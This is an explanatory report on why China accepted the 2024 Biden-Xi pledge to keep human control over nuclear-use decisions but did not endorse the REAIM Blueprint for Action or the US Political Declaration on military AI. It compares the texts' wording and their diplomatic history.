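# Why China accepted a bilateral pledge on human control of nuclear weapons but stayed out of wider military AI declarations

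## What did China agree to, and what did it decline?

On 16 November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping, meeting in Lima, Peru, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the two countries' first such statement. Two months earlier, China had sent a delegation to a summit in Seoul on military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) but declined to support the summit's outcome document, the Blueprint for Action, which contains a similar clause on nuclear weapons among many other provisions. China has also never supported the Political Declaration, a set of guidelines on military AI that the United States drafted in 2023 and invited every state to join.

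China thus accepted a single sentence and stayed out of two longer documents that deal with overlapping dangers. Its government has said little about why. News reports have often been wrong about what kind of text each one is, so it helps to clarify that before considering China's possible reasons.

### Some terms

All three texts are political commitments rather than treaties. A government that makes such a commitment promises something in public but takes on no duty under international law. If it breaks the promise, other governments can cite its words against it. Endorsing a text means declaring political support for it. Journalists often write that states "signed" the Blueprint, which makes it sound more binding than it is.

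The Lima agreement exists only in readouts, which are governments' own published summaries of a meeting. After two leaders meet, each side usually writes one, and the two may differ in emphasis or in what they leave out.

Nuclear command and control means the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state considers, orders and carries out the use of nuclear weapons. Specialists often call it NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications. A leader's decision to launch is one step in that process. Much of the work before that decision suits decision-support software, which gathers or filters information or recommends actions but leaves the formal decision to a person. For example, a program might read satellite data, classify a flash of heat as a missile launch and show a commander a short list of responses. The commander still decides, but relies on information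 the program has selected and interpreted. A pledge about the decision to use nuclear weapons plainly covers the commander's decision, but it is much less clear whether it also covers the program.

*Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes efforts to govern AI in nuclear weapons as centred on keeping a "human in the loop" in nuclear command and control. Roughly, this means that the system cannot go from warning to launch without a person taking part.

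### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi met on the sidelines of that year's summit of Asia-Pacific economies and, according to the White House readout, affirmed the "need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Only these two governments took part, and they created no way for other states to join.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, briefed reporters the same day. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he presented the sentence as a basic principle the two countries could build on. He worried about the longer-term risk that two nuclear powers with strong AI might prove unable to agree on anything in this area, though he did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. When a reporter asked whether he had any assurance that the incoming Trump administration would carry the agreement out, he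 replied, "No, obviously not." A political commitment on its own lasts only as long as the governments concerned choose to keep it.

There is no serious doubt that China agreed to the sentence, since its foreign ministry also published it, in two separate accounts. The ministry's first summary, titled *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), has the two leaders "stressing" the need for human control where the American readout has them "affirming" it. A few hours later the ministry's spokesperson issued a fuller account, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which uses "affirmed" and places the sentence among the "common understandings" that the leaders had reached.

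After the nuclear sentence, the White House readout has a second sentence about developing military AI in general in a "prudent and responsible manner". China's first summary omits this sentence, but the spokesperson's later account includes it. Anyone who read only the first Chinese summary would wrongly conclude that Beijing had accepted the nuclear sentence and nothing else on military AI. The second sentence is, however, far vaguer than anything in the two documents that China stayed out of.

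### The Political Declaration

The United States presented its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* on 16 February 2023 in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series started by the Netherlands and South Korea. The Declaration was not the summit's outcome document. IET's *Global summit calls for responsible use of AI in the military* quotes Bonnie Jenkins, then the US under secretary of state for arms control, as saying "We invite all states to join us", so China could have joined at any time.

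The revised version of November 2023 contains ten measures. For example, states should review the legality of their military AI, have senior officials oversee its riskiest applications, train the people who use it, test it throughout its working life, and be able to switch it off when it behaves in unintended ways. Endorsing states also agree to carry out the measures, publish "appropriate information" about how they are doing so, and keep meeting.

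The Declaration covers more than weapons. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain that "military AI capabilities" include decision support at every level of command, as well as payroll, recruitment and promotion systems. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon official, helped develop the Declaration, so this is close to an authoritative reading, at least of what Washington meant. He and Chris Jenks also state firmly that the Declaration does not add to or change obligations under international law.

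The United States dropped the first version's provision on AI in nuclear command and control, a change that bears directly on the comparison with Lima. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025) reports that few states had endorsed the first version, and that some were reluctant because they thought the provision would legitimise nuclear weapons. Since November 2023, a state has been able to endorse the Declaration without making any specific promise about nuclear weapons.

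Published counts of supporters vary, mainly because the list kept growing. Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023. Later that month, the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) listed 45 governments besides the United States. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) puts the total at 54 at the time of the endorsing states' first plenary meeting in March 2024, and Palayer and Bruun give 58 for the end of that year.

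China is not on the State Department's list of states endorsing the Declaration. Wang, reporting for the *South China Morning Post* when the list came out, called China "notably absent". Some websites that compile such information wrongly show China as an endorser. The confusion may come from the Hague summit, where China endorsed a short "call to action" that the summit issued separately from the American text.

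### The Blueprint for Action

The Blueprint came out of the second REAIM summit, which met in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024. South Korea hosted it. *The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024 Opening Session* (2024), a notice from the South Korean foreign ministry, lists the co-hosts as the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom. The United States is not among them. It attended and endorsed the result, as dozens of other states did, and to describe the Blueprint as an American text that China turned down is simply an error. (The mistake is an easy one to make, given that the Political Declaration was launched at the previous summit in the same series.)

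The United States may have influenced the wording, but that does not mean it wrote the document. The nuclear clause closely follows a pledge that the United States, the United Kingdom and France made in a 2022 joint paper, which the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes. A Chinese diplomat could have recognised the phrasing.

Delegates from 96 countries attended by invitation. The organisers left Russia out because of its invasion of Ukraine, but they invited China, which accepted.

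The Blueprint they discussed was broad. Its text, given in REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), opens with AI's potential to change "every aspect of military affairs", and mentions intelligence, training and logistics as well as operations. Palayer and Bruun count 20 actions under three headings: the effects of AI on peace and security, responsible use, and future governance. The text highlights decision support for combat, cyber operations and electronic warfare, among other matters. The clause on human control of nuclear weapons takes up part of one paragraph. Like the Political Declaration, the Blueprint is not legally binding.

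On 12 September, South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs put the number of supporters at 61 in *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). Palayer and Bruun gave 63 the following year. Early press reports of "about 60" are consistent with either figure. China was among around 30 governments present at Seoul that did not endorse, as were India and Israel.

The year before it declined to endorse the blueprint for military AI, China was one of roughly 60 countries that backed a modest call to action at The Hague, according to Lee's Reuters report from Seoul, *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*. Officials thought the blueprint was more "action-oriented", Lee reports. China stayed out again at the third summit, in February 2026, and this time the United States did too, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration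 on AI use in military* (2026).

### Declining is not rejecting

As the Seoul summit was closing, the news agency AFP published a story that *Fortune* ran under the headline *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). The story itself is accurate enough. It describes a non-binding declaration that China did not sign and quotes the nuclear clause, under which states would "maintain human control and involvement for all actions" concerning nuclear use. But the headline suggests that China had considered and refused a ban on machines launching nuclear weapons.

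China's absence from the list of governments that endorsed the Blueprint is evidence that it objected to something or saw too little to gain from joining, but it is not evidence about any particular clause. The text was not binding, so it banned nothing, and governments could only endorse it as a whole, with no separate vote on nuclear weapons. A government that disliked a paragraph on cyber operations, the choice of hosts, or the idea of settling such matters outside the United Nations would have been missing from the list, as would one that wanted to keep the option of an automated launch.

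Xi's affirmation of human control in Lima, two months after the Blueprint, doesn't establish that China had agreed with the Blueprint's nuclear clause all along. China may have agreed with it and stayed out for other reasons. But the clause covers "all actions" concerning nuclear use, while the Lima sentence covers "the decision", and a government could accept the narrower wording while disliking the wider.

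At Sullivan's briefing in Lima, a reporter repeated the headline description of the Seoul document as a deal against the use of AI in nuclear launches, recalled that China had refused it, and asked whether Beijing had changed its position. Sullivan did not correct the description. "I can't speak to their decision-making," he said. When the reporter pressed him, he added only that the two sides had reached this agreement since the leaders' previous meeting, in Woodside, California, in November 2023.

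### What China said after Seoul

The foreign ministry's main public comment came on 11 September 2024, the day after the summit ended, when a reporter from Dragon TV, a Chinese broadcaster, asked for details of China's attendance. Spokesperson Mao Ning's answer is in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024). She pointed to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had put forward in October 2023 as a statement of China's own proposals. She said China had sent its delegation "upon invitation" and listed the principles the delegation had explained in Seoul, such as a prudent and responsible attitude, a people-centred approach and support for multilateralism. No reporter at the press conference asked about the Blueprint, and Mao did not mention it or say that China had not endorsed it.

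The state-run Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024) acknowledged that China had not backed the document, but only by complaining that Reuters and other foreign media had "hyped" the point. It did not explain the decision. It reported that the head of the delegation, Ma Shengkun, a deputy director general for arms control at the foreign ministry, urged all countries, especially the major powers, to respect one another's security concerns and avoid an arms race. He also recommended risk assessment and personnel training.

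Those last recommendations would fit in the Political Declaration, which includes training among its ten measures. This counts somewhat against the idea that China objects to the general substance of such texts. It is weak evidence, though, because recommending training in a speech is a smaller commitment than a government's promise to train its own forces and report on the results. Mao Ning's stress on multilateralism may be a polite way of saying that China prefers the United Nations to invitation-only summits, or it may be a stock phrase that Chinese officials use on many subjects.

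The Chinese embassy in Seoul did not immediately reply to AFP in September. In November, the foreign ministry did not immediately answer a request for comment on the Lima statement, according to the Reuters report in Dawn, *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’*.

### Three possible explanations

China's motives therefore have to be inferred from the texts and from what China did in other cases. Outside observers began guessing within weeks. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024) suggested that Beijing was wary of any framework that might slow its military use of AI, that it may have felt it was already shaping global norms through its own initiatives, and that it prefers processes led by the United Nations to agreements it regards as Western. The foundation had no inside knowledge, and its guesses, though reasonable,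 point to different causes.

The simplest explanation is that the Lima pledge was narrow and asked little of China. It covers one decision, which no leader is likely to want to hand over to AI anyway. The Blueprint and the Declaration cover intelligence, planning, testing and training, where a promise might limit what the Chinese armed forces build. If this explanation is right, China should accept narrow or undemanding commitments no matter who proposes them, and avoid broad, demanding ones even when it helped draft them.

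Authorship is a different kind of reason to decline a text. The United States wrote the Political Declaration and then asked others to support it, whereas the Lima sentence could not exist without China's consent. A government that cares about authorship may reject a text whose content it could accept, because endorsing it would mean accepting a rival's right to set the terms. This explanation fits the Blueprint less well because the United States was not a host, though three of the hosts are its treaty allies, two in Europe and one in Asia.

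Another possible explanation is the forum in which states agree a text. In Lima, two presidents dealt with each other as equals. The Seoul summit was by invitation, with five hosts and close to a hundred countries attending, and took place outside the United Nations, where China has a permanent seat on the Security Council. On this view, China might accept wording in one forum that it would reject in another.

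The Lima sentence differed from the Seoul document in all these respects. It was shorter and required less of China, China helped to settle its wording, and the leaders agreed it between themselves. Each explanation therefore predicts what happened in 2024, and the two events alone cannot show which is right. Telling the explanations apart would require cases in which what is required of China, who writes the text and the forum do not all change together.

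## How did Washington and Beijing reach the nuclear sentence?

The principle that Xi accepted in Lima came from the United States, Britain and France. In a joint paper in 2022, the three governments promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear use, and Washington later urged China and Russia to make a similar promise. Neither Washington nor Beijing has published a record of the talks behind the Lima statement. Press briefings, ministry statements and readouts give a fair outline of the events around those talks, but they offer the least detail on the autumn of 2024, when the two sides probably settled the wording.

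### Woodside and the two tracks

A nuclear pledge had looked possible a year earlier. On 11 November 2023, four days before Biden and Xi met at Woodside, the *South China Morning Post* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the two presidents were about to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons such as drones and in the control of nuclear warheads. The presidents made no such pledge at the meeting. They affirmed that government experts from both countries should meet to address the risks of advanced AI systems, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The newspaper's sources may have been describing a draft that was never agreed, or only what one side hoped for.

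Washington and Beijing discussed nuclear weapons themselves in separate talks. On 6 November 2023, American and Chinese officials held consultations on arms control and non-proliferation. The Americans proposed that the two countries notify each other of missile launches, set up a crisis hotline and take steps to avoid incidents in space. *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024) reports that Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state, told a Senate committee the following May that China had given no "substantive response" to these proposals and had declined a follow-up meeting.

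None of the three proposals concerned AI. Diplomats could treat a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons as nuclear policy or as AI safety, so they could discuss it in either the arms control consultations or the U.S.-China dialogue on AI. China later suspended the consultations but did not announce a suspension of the AI dialogue.

### The appeal of May 2024

On 26 April 2024 the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, agreed in Beijing to hold the AI talks within weeks. Six days later Paul Dean, a senior arms control official at the State Department, briefed journalists in Asia online. One of them asked about cyber attacks and whether the United States would press China on keeping a human as the final decision-maker. Dean was unsure whether the question concerned nuclear weapons, but he answered as if it did. He said that the United States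 "would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI", that it had made this commitment publicly with Britain and France, and that it "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation" (U.S. State Department, *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean*, 2024).

This aside became the headline of Torode's (2024) report for Reuters, *US official urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI*. The Chinese defence ministry did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

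Dean had asked for a Chinese statement like the Western one, which he thought would be especially welcome among the P5, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, all of which have nuclear weapons. Biden got a different result in Lima, where China affirmed the principle together with the United States alone, and Russia had no part in it.

Nothing else said in the briefing suggested a deal. A reporter from the Japanese agency Kyodo asked Dean whether the talks with China could lead to controls on AI in nuclear command and control. Dean instead spoke at length about the Political Declaration, and on nuclear stability he said "we need a willing partner".

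### Geneva

Before the AI talks in Geneva on 14 May, reporters asked a senior American official whether the nuclear issue would be a priority. The official expected "a discussion of the full range of risks" and would not say more, according to a Reuters report that TechCentral carried.

The lists of participants suggest that neither side had come to negotiate about nuclear forces. The American delegation came from the White House and the State and Commerce departments. The White House statement lists Chinese officials from the foreign ministry, the ministries for science and industry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. It names no defence officials from either country and does not list nuclear weapons as a subject.

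After the Geneva talks, American officials complained of China's "misuse of AI", and Chinese officials of "restrictions and pressure" from Washington (Keaten and Chan, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*, Associated Press, 2024). The talks produced no decisions or joint statement, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024), published by the Vietnamese state broadcaster's VOV World after the Lima meeting, said the Geneva talks were not believed to have touched on nuclear decision-making. The talks may have got officials used to discussing AI risk with one another, but there is no public evidence that they produced any part of the nuclear sentence.

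### China suspends the arms control talks

On 17 July 2024, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian announced that China would hold off on a new round of arms control consultations. He blamed American arms sales to Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. He said the sales had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" and that the responsibility lay fully with the United States (DW, *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales*, 2024).

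Lin's explanation is official and on the record, unlike most of this account, but it may be incomplete. China had already declined a follow-up meeting by mid-May, two months before the announcement, so Liang (2024), in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, describes Lin as confirming that China had rejected the American offer. Taiwan may have been the reason all along, or Beijing may have cited it later to justify a refusal it preferred for other reasons. Jenkins wanted China to be more open about its nuclear forces, which the US Defense Department expected to grow from about 500 operational warheads to 1,000 by 2030. A government in the middle of such an expansion could easily find those consultations unwelcome.

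In February 2024 China also urged the largest nuclear powers to negotiate a "no first use" treaty, in which each would pledge not to use nuclear weapons first against the others. Jenkins told the senators that she knew of a specific Chinese proposal, but that the relevant American agencies would have to consider it together. She also asked how such a policy fitted with China's buildup. In Lima, the Americans got their principle into the text, but none of the published accounts of the meeting mentions no first use.

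Some practical restraint continued despite the suspension. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the President's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), held before Lima, a senior official said that both countries had that year, for the first time, notified each other before launching intercontinental ballistic missiles. Launch notification was one of the ideas that Jenkins had said China did not properly answer. China was therefore willing to take at least one step while refusing the consultations where the Americans had proposed it.

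### The unexplained autumn

In late August, Jake Sullivan made his first trip to China as national security adviser. At his press conference in Beijing, he listed four meetings with Wang Yi since May 2023. The official on the background call said the two governments had been working towards the Lima meeting since that visit.

Preparations for Lima had already begun when China declined to endorse the Blueprint in Seoul on 10 September. If the nuclear sentence was part of those preparations from the start, Chinese officials may have stayed out of the Blueprint knowing that they could soon affirm its least controversial idea directly with the Americans. If the sentence came up only later, Beijing must have become more willing to state the principle within about nine weeks, or the Americans must have found wording that suited it. No published document shows when the sentence entered the talks.

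China had at some point refused American officials. When the Seoul summit ended, GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* reported that the White House had earlier disclosed that China was unwilling to commit itself. It is not clear whether China objected to the principle, the wording or being asked at all.

In October, Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI. It explicitly prohibited using AI to get around existing protocols for launching nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. In Lima, Biden could therefore ask Xi to affirm a limit he had just imposed on the US government. This may have made the request more credible, but no Chinese official has cited the memorandum as a reason for agreeing, and the American position had been public since 2022.

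The two governments probably negotiated the agreement before the meeting, although GZERO Media writes that the two presidents "hashed out the agreement" during their 90 minutes together. When a reporter in Lima told Sullivan "you obviously negotiated this ahead of time", he did not dispute it. The timing also suggests this. Biden's opening remarks began at 4.06 p.m., and the Chinese foreign ministry's first English account is timestamped 8.28 the next morning. If that is Beijing time, the ministry published a long and carefully worded text within about two hours of the end of the meeting.

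### The readouts side by side

China published its first account in Chinese and English. The Chinese text appears in a dispatch by Han and Yang, reporters for the state news agency Xinhua. The table shows the Chinese wording on nuclear weapons beside the three English versions.

| Account | Who holds the view | Wording on nuclear weapons | Also mentions military AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House readout | Biden and Xi together | "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Yes |
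| First Chinese account, in Chinese (Han and Yang) | 两国元首 (the two heads of state) | 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定 | No |
| First Chinese account, in English (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs) | Biden and Xi together | "stressed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| Spokesperson's account, in English (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs) | Biden and Xi together | "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Yes |

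All four versions attribute the view to both presidents. Chinese accounts of such meetings usually also include passages that report each leader's remarks separately, and this one does. For instance, it reports the assurance that the United States does not seek a new Cold War as Biden's own statement. If Beijing had wanted to distance itself from the nuclear principle, it could have attributed that to Biden alone too.

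The Chinese text deals with AI in a single sentence. It opens with 两国元首认为 ("the two heads of state held that"), then covers the dialogue on AI governance, the UN resolutions and the need for international cooperation, and ends with the nuclear clause, roughly "[they] should maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The sentence has no verb meaning "stressed". A verb meaning "affirmed" (确认) comes before the words on cooperation, but it is unclear whether it also applies to the nuclear clause. The ministry's translators made that clause a separate sentence and added "stressed", so the difference between "stressed" and "affirmed" in the English versions is too slight to reveal any reluctance.

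The Chinese clause is also a little awkward, and a reader could even take it as a call to maintain a decision that humans control nuclear use. Such awkwardness often comes from translating a foreign phrase closely. That would fit an American draft, but this is a guess based on style.

China's first account omits the sentence on military AI. It also omits two points in the American readout, addressing the risks of AI systems and improving AI safety, though the spokesperson restored both. So when Chinese officials shortened the passage on AI, they cut the general language about risk and kept the nuclear clause.

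None of the four versions uses the term AI in the nuclear clause. The connection to AI comes from the surrounding passage, which is entirely about it. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), a two-paragraph item on the Chinese government's website, made the connection explicit, saying that humans "instead of AI" should have control.

### Why start with this principle?

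The only official explanation of the choice is Sullivan's account of American reasoning. In the White House transcript of his Lima briefing, he called human control a "straightforward proposition" and a good place to begin. He saw the agreement as a foundation for work with China on both nuclear risk and AI safety.

When a reporter asked whether "nuclear risk reduction" meant arms control, Sullivan said that arms control is about how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them, while risk reduction covers the practices that help governments avoid mistakes and miscalculation. The distinction is standard, but it was also convenient because China had broken off arms control talks four months earlier, and Sullivan's definition put the Lima statement outside arms control. He did not say whether he had this in mind.

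Sullivan's admission that no danger was imminent is believable, because an official announcing a safeguard would normally have some interest in playing up the danger. It also changes our understanding of the agreement's purpose. If his real worry was that the two powers might never agree on anything in these fields, the sentence was valuable largely because it showed they could, and an easy principle served that purpose better than a difficult one.

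He was careful about what would come next. He was "not projecting" further steps, and whether China took any would be up to China.

### How much does the timing explain?

Biden was about to leave office when he met Xi, eleven days after Trump won the 5 November election. The Diplomat's *Biden, Xi Reflect on Evolutions in China-US Relations in Their Final Meeting* (2024) argued that initiatives under a lame-duck president have little value and that Xi was trying to set baselines for Trump. The timing doesn't clearly explain why China accepted the nuclear sentence. China may have been more willing to please a president who would soon be gone, but it also had less reason to, since he could offer little in return. The United States Institute of Peace, a research body funded by Congress, listed the nuclear agreement among the meeting's notable outcomes "despite" the lame-duck period.

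The timing makes it less certain that Xi agreed to the sentence with Trump in mind. Biden had ended his re-election campaign in July, so when Sullivan and his hosts started preparing in August, they knew Biden would be leaving office but not who would replace him. Xi might have wanted a baseline for whichever candidate won, or he might have approved the sentence only after the election, but there is no evidence for either.

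Xi's wish for a smooth handover, however, is well documented. In his opening remarks, he said China was ready to work with the new administration towards "a steady transition" (Biden, 2024, *Remarks in a Meeting With President Xi Jinping of China*). The foreign ministry's spokesperson said the conversation had focused partly on managing differences during the change of government. Biden wanted much the same. He planned to tell Xi that the two countries needed "stability, clarity, predictability", according to an NPR preview published by GPB, a public broadcaster in Georgia. He was also trying to cement his gains with Xi, according to NPR's correspondent in NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

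So both leaders had a reason to want a friendly meeting, but it is conjecture that this led to the nuclear sentence. Neither Xi nor his officials said that he had affirmed human control for the sake of the transition, and he had other ways to show goodwill. An obvious one was to resume the arms control consultations. The accounts of the meeting list several channels that the two sides wanted to keep open, including military ones, but not those consultations.

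Another suggestion is that the leaders needed something to announce. The best evidence is the spokesperson's list of "common understandings" from Lima. Much of it repeats earlier principles, praises existing channels or reviews progress since Woodside, so the nuclear sentence stands out as new. The spokesperson also described Xi as meeting Biden "upon request", which makes the Americans look like the keener party. However, American officials had lowered expectations. Three days before the meeting, the official on the White House background call said, "There's not a long list of outcomes or deliverables." The official did not mention the nuclear sentence, either because the two sides had not finished it or because the White House was saving it for the day of the meeting. A short joint principle suits a meeting of this sort, which helps to explain why there was a sentence but not why the leaders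 chose nuclear weapons as its subject.

The evidence is stronger for the UN resolutions, because both governments mention them in the same passage as the nuclear principle. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on AI, which China co-sponsored. At the start of July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build their AI capacity, which the United States co-sponsored. The American readout describes the leaders as "building on" their AI dialogue and the two co-sponsorships, and the Chinese spokesperson used the words "on this basis". Both governments therefore presented the resolutions as groundwork for what they agreed about AI in Lima.

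It is less clear that Beijing accepted the nuclear sentence in exchange for Washington's support for the Chinese resolution, because China had already co-sponsored the American one. The goodwill was also limited. China suspended the arms control consultations about two weeks after the General Assembly adopted the Chinese resolution, and declined to endorse the Blueprint in September. The American official said that the bilateral discussions on AI had "paved the way" for China to co-sponsor the American resolution in March, but the first formal talks were in May. Earlier, informal contacts may have helped, since the Geneva talks followed months of preparation. If they did not, the official oversimplified the history.

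Taiwan is the only dispute to which China has publicly tied a nuclear matter. On the public evidence, the condition it set in July applied to the consultations but not to a statement of principle between the two presidents. Xi affirmed human control in Lima even though the readouts record no US concession on arms sales to Taiwan. The White House said its Taiwan policy was unchanged, and Xi repeated at the meeting that Taiwan was a red line. Beijing may have made a private trade over something else.

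## Do the three texts ask for the same thing?

The three texts call for different things. The Lima statement calls for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Blueprint calls for human control over the actions that inform and carry out that decision. The final Political Declaration has no nuclear clause and deals mainly with how armed forces should build, test and supervise AI.

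### The decision and the actions around it

In Lima, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024).

"Maintain" implies that people already have this control, so neither government was admitting that it had anything to change. "The need" is a little weaker than a promise, because Biden and Xi agreed that maintaining control is necessary but did not say that their own governments would do it. The American, British and French paper of 2022 used the firmer "we will maintain". Read literally, "the decision to use" covers only that decision, not the information the leader receives beforehand, the orders sent afterwards or any later decision to stop.

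The sentence is broader in one respect than people usually assume, because it does not mention AI. A crude mechanical trigger that fired missiles without human involvement would go against it as much as an advanced AI system that did the same. Sullivan nevertheless told reporters that it concerned AI and nuclear doctrine, according to the White House transcript of his briefing.

The Blueprint's nuclear clause is harder to interpret, and press reports made it look broader than it is. AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) and GZERO Media both quoted it as requiring human control and involvement "for all actions" concerning nuclear weapons employment, with an ellipsis replacing the words that limit which actions it covers. The shortened version could cover target planning, exercises and the upkeep of launch software. The full text from REAIM (2024) calls it "especially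 crucial to maintain human control and involvement for all actions" that are "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment".

"Critical" narrows the clause to the actions that matter most, and each state can decide which those are because the Blueprint doesn't assign that judgment to anyone. "Informing" extends the clause to the warnings and assessments a leader receives before deciding, and "executing" extends it to sending and carrying out the order. "Concerning" is broad enough to include a decision to stop using nuclear weapons as well as a decision to start. "Involvement" presumably adds something to "control", but the Blueprint defines neither word.

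The formula is standard American wording. According to an article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, it almost matches a line in the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to "decisions by the President to initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment". The international versions replace "decisions by the President" with "sovereign decisions", presumably because the people who make these decisions differ from state to state.

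The Blueprint's clause covers informing and executing a decision but does not mention making it. The clause plainly assumes that people make the decision, so no government could seriously argue that it had kept the clause while letting a machine decide to launch. The Lima sentence covers only the making of the decision, so it is misleading to describe it as an extract from the Blueprint.

The Blueprint is also weaker in form than the headlines about it suggested. Its opening invites "all stakeholders", including companies and universities, to stress, recognise or affirm a list of points. A state that endorses it therefore agrees that human control is crucial, much as Biden and Xi agreed that it is needed, but neither text uses the "we will" wording of the 2022 text.

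### The clause that Washington dropped

Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists the twelve practices in the first version of the Political Declaration, from February 2023. The second is the nuclear clause that Washington later dropped. Its wording on human control and involvement later reappeared in the Blueprint.

American officials and outside analysts explained its removal differently. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) says that American consultations with allies had suggested that the subject needed "much more discussion", a phrase from Bonnie Jenkins's remarks at the Declaration's launch that November. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024) attributes the removal to a reluctance to legitimise nuclear weapons, a more specific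 reason that Palayer and Bruun also report. A rule about the proper way to use nuclear weapons implies that a proper way exists, which a government that wants to abolish them may refuse to concede.

The two accounts are compatible, since a diplomat might say that such an objection needs "much more discussion". The Blueprint offers some support for Depp's version. Its nuclear clause ends "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons", which looks like an answer to the same complaint. Dozens of states without nuclear weapons endorsed the Blueprint with that wording.

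China's absence from the final Declaration is therefore no evidence of its view on human control over nuclear weapons, because that text had no nuclear clause. Its failure to endorse the first version is hardly better evidence. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*, a note that the American Society of International Law published at the end of October 2023, reports that no endorsing states had yet been announced. China was in the same position as Britain and Japan, which joined once the text had changed.

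When asked about nuclear command and control at a briefing in May 2024, Paul Dean discussed the Political Declaration instead of answering. By then, the change had left the Declaration with nothing specific on the subject.

The State Department's largest cut was the nuclear clause, but it also changed much else between February and November. The table lists the main changes.

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
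|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Human control and involvement for critical actions | No clause |
| Law | "Effective steps" to ensure that states "only" use AI lawfully | "Appropriate steps" to ensure that they use it lawfully |
| Human judgement | Appropriate care, "including appropriate levels of human judgment" | Appropriate care |
| Principles | "Adopt, publish, and implement" | "Adopt and implement" |
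| Records | Auditable | Transparent to a state's own defence personnel, and auditable by them |
| Training | Understand what a system can and cannot do | The same, and guard against automation bias |
| Switching off | States should design systems so that this is possible | One example of an appropriate safeguard |
| Exports | States should discuss how the practices apply | No mention |

Several changes outside the nuclear clause made the text easier to satisfy. In the February version, states should build in the ability to switch off a misbehaving system, but by November this was only an example of what they might do. Depp judges that, apart from the nuclear clause, every change was either an improvement or exceedingly minor. That is right about the changes on records and training, but too generous about the others.

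The deletion of "human judgment" from the draft Declaration matters most for the comparison with Lima. The final Declaration's opening paragraph refers to a "responsible human chain of command and control", and one of its ten measures concerns training people to make informed judgments, but none of the measures requires a person to control any particular decision. Commentators who group the Declaration with Lima as pledges on human control are describing the draft rather than the final text.

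The U.S. State Department kept the pledge to continue discussing the practices but moved it to a list of commitments at the end of the text. Depp is mistaken in writing that the United States abandoned it. The twelve practices became ten measures because this one moved and another disappeared.

### The ten measures

The final Declaration applies to the development, deployment or use of "military AI capabilities", a term that Steene and Jenks interpret broadly enough to include payroll software. Its measures, lettered A to J, fall into a few groups.

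Measure A is a general commitment by states to have their armed forces adopt the principles. Under Measure B, states should take steps, such as legal reviews, to ensure that their use of military AI meets their legal obligations, and should consider how AI could help protect civilians.

Under Measure C, senior officials should oversee systems with "high-consequence applications". Steene and Jenks point out that the measure covers development and deployment but not use. They give the example of the Pentagon's rule that senior officials must review most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development begins and again before the armed forces field them. Once a system is in service, the Declaration relies on legal steps and the system's operators.

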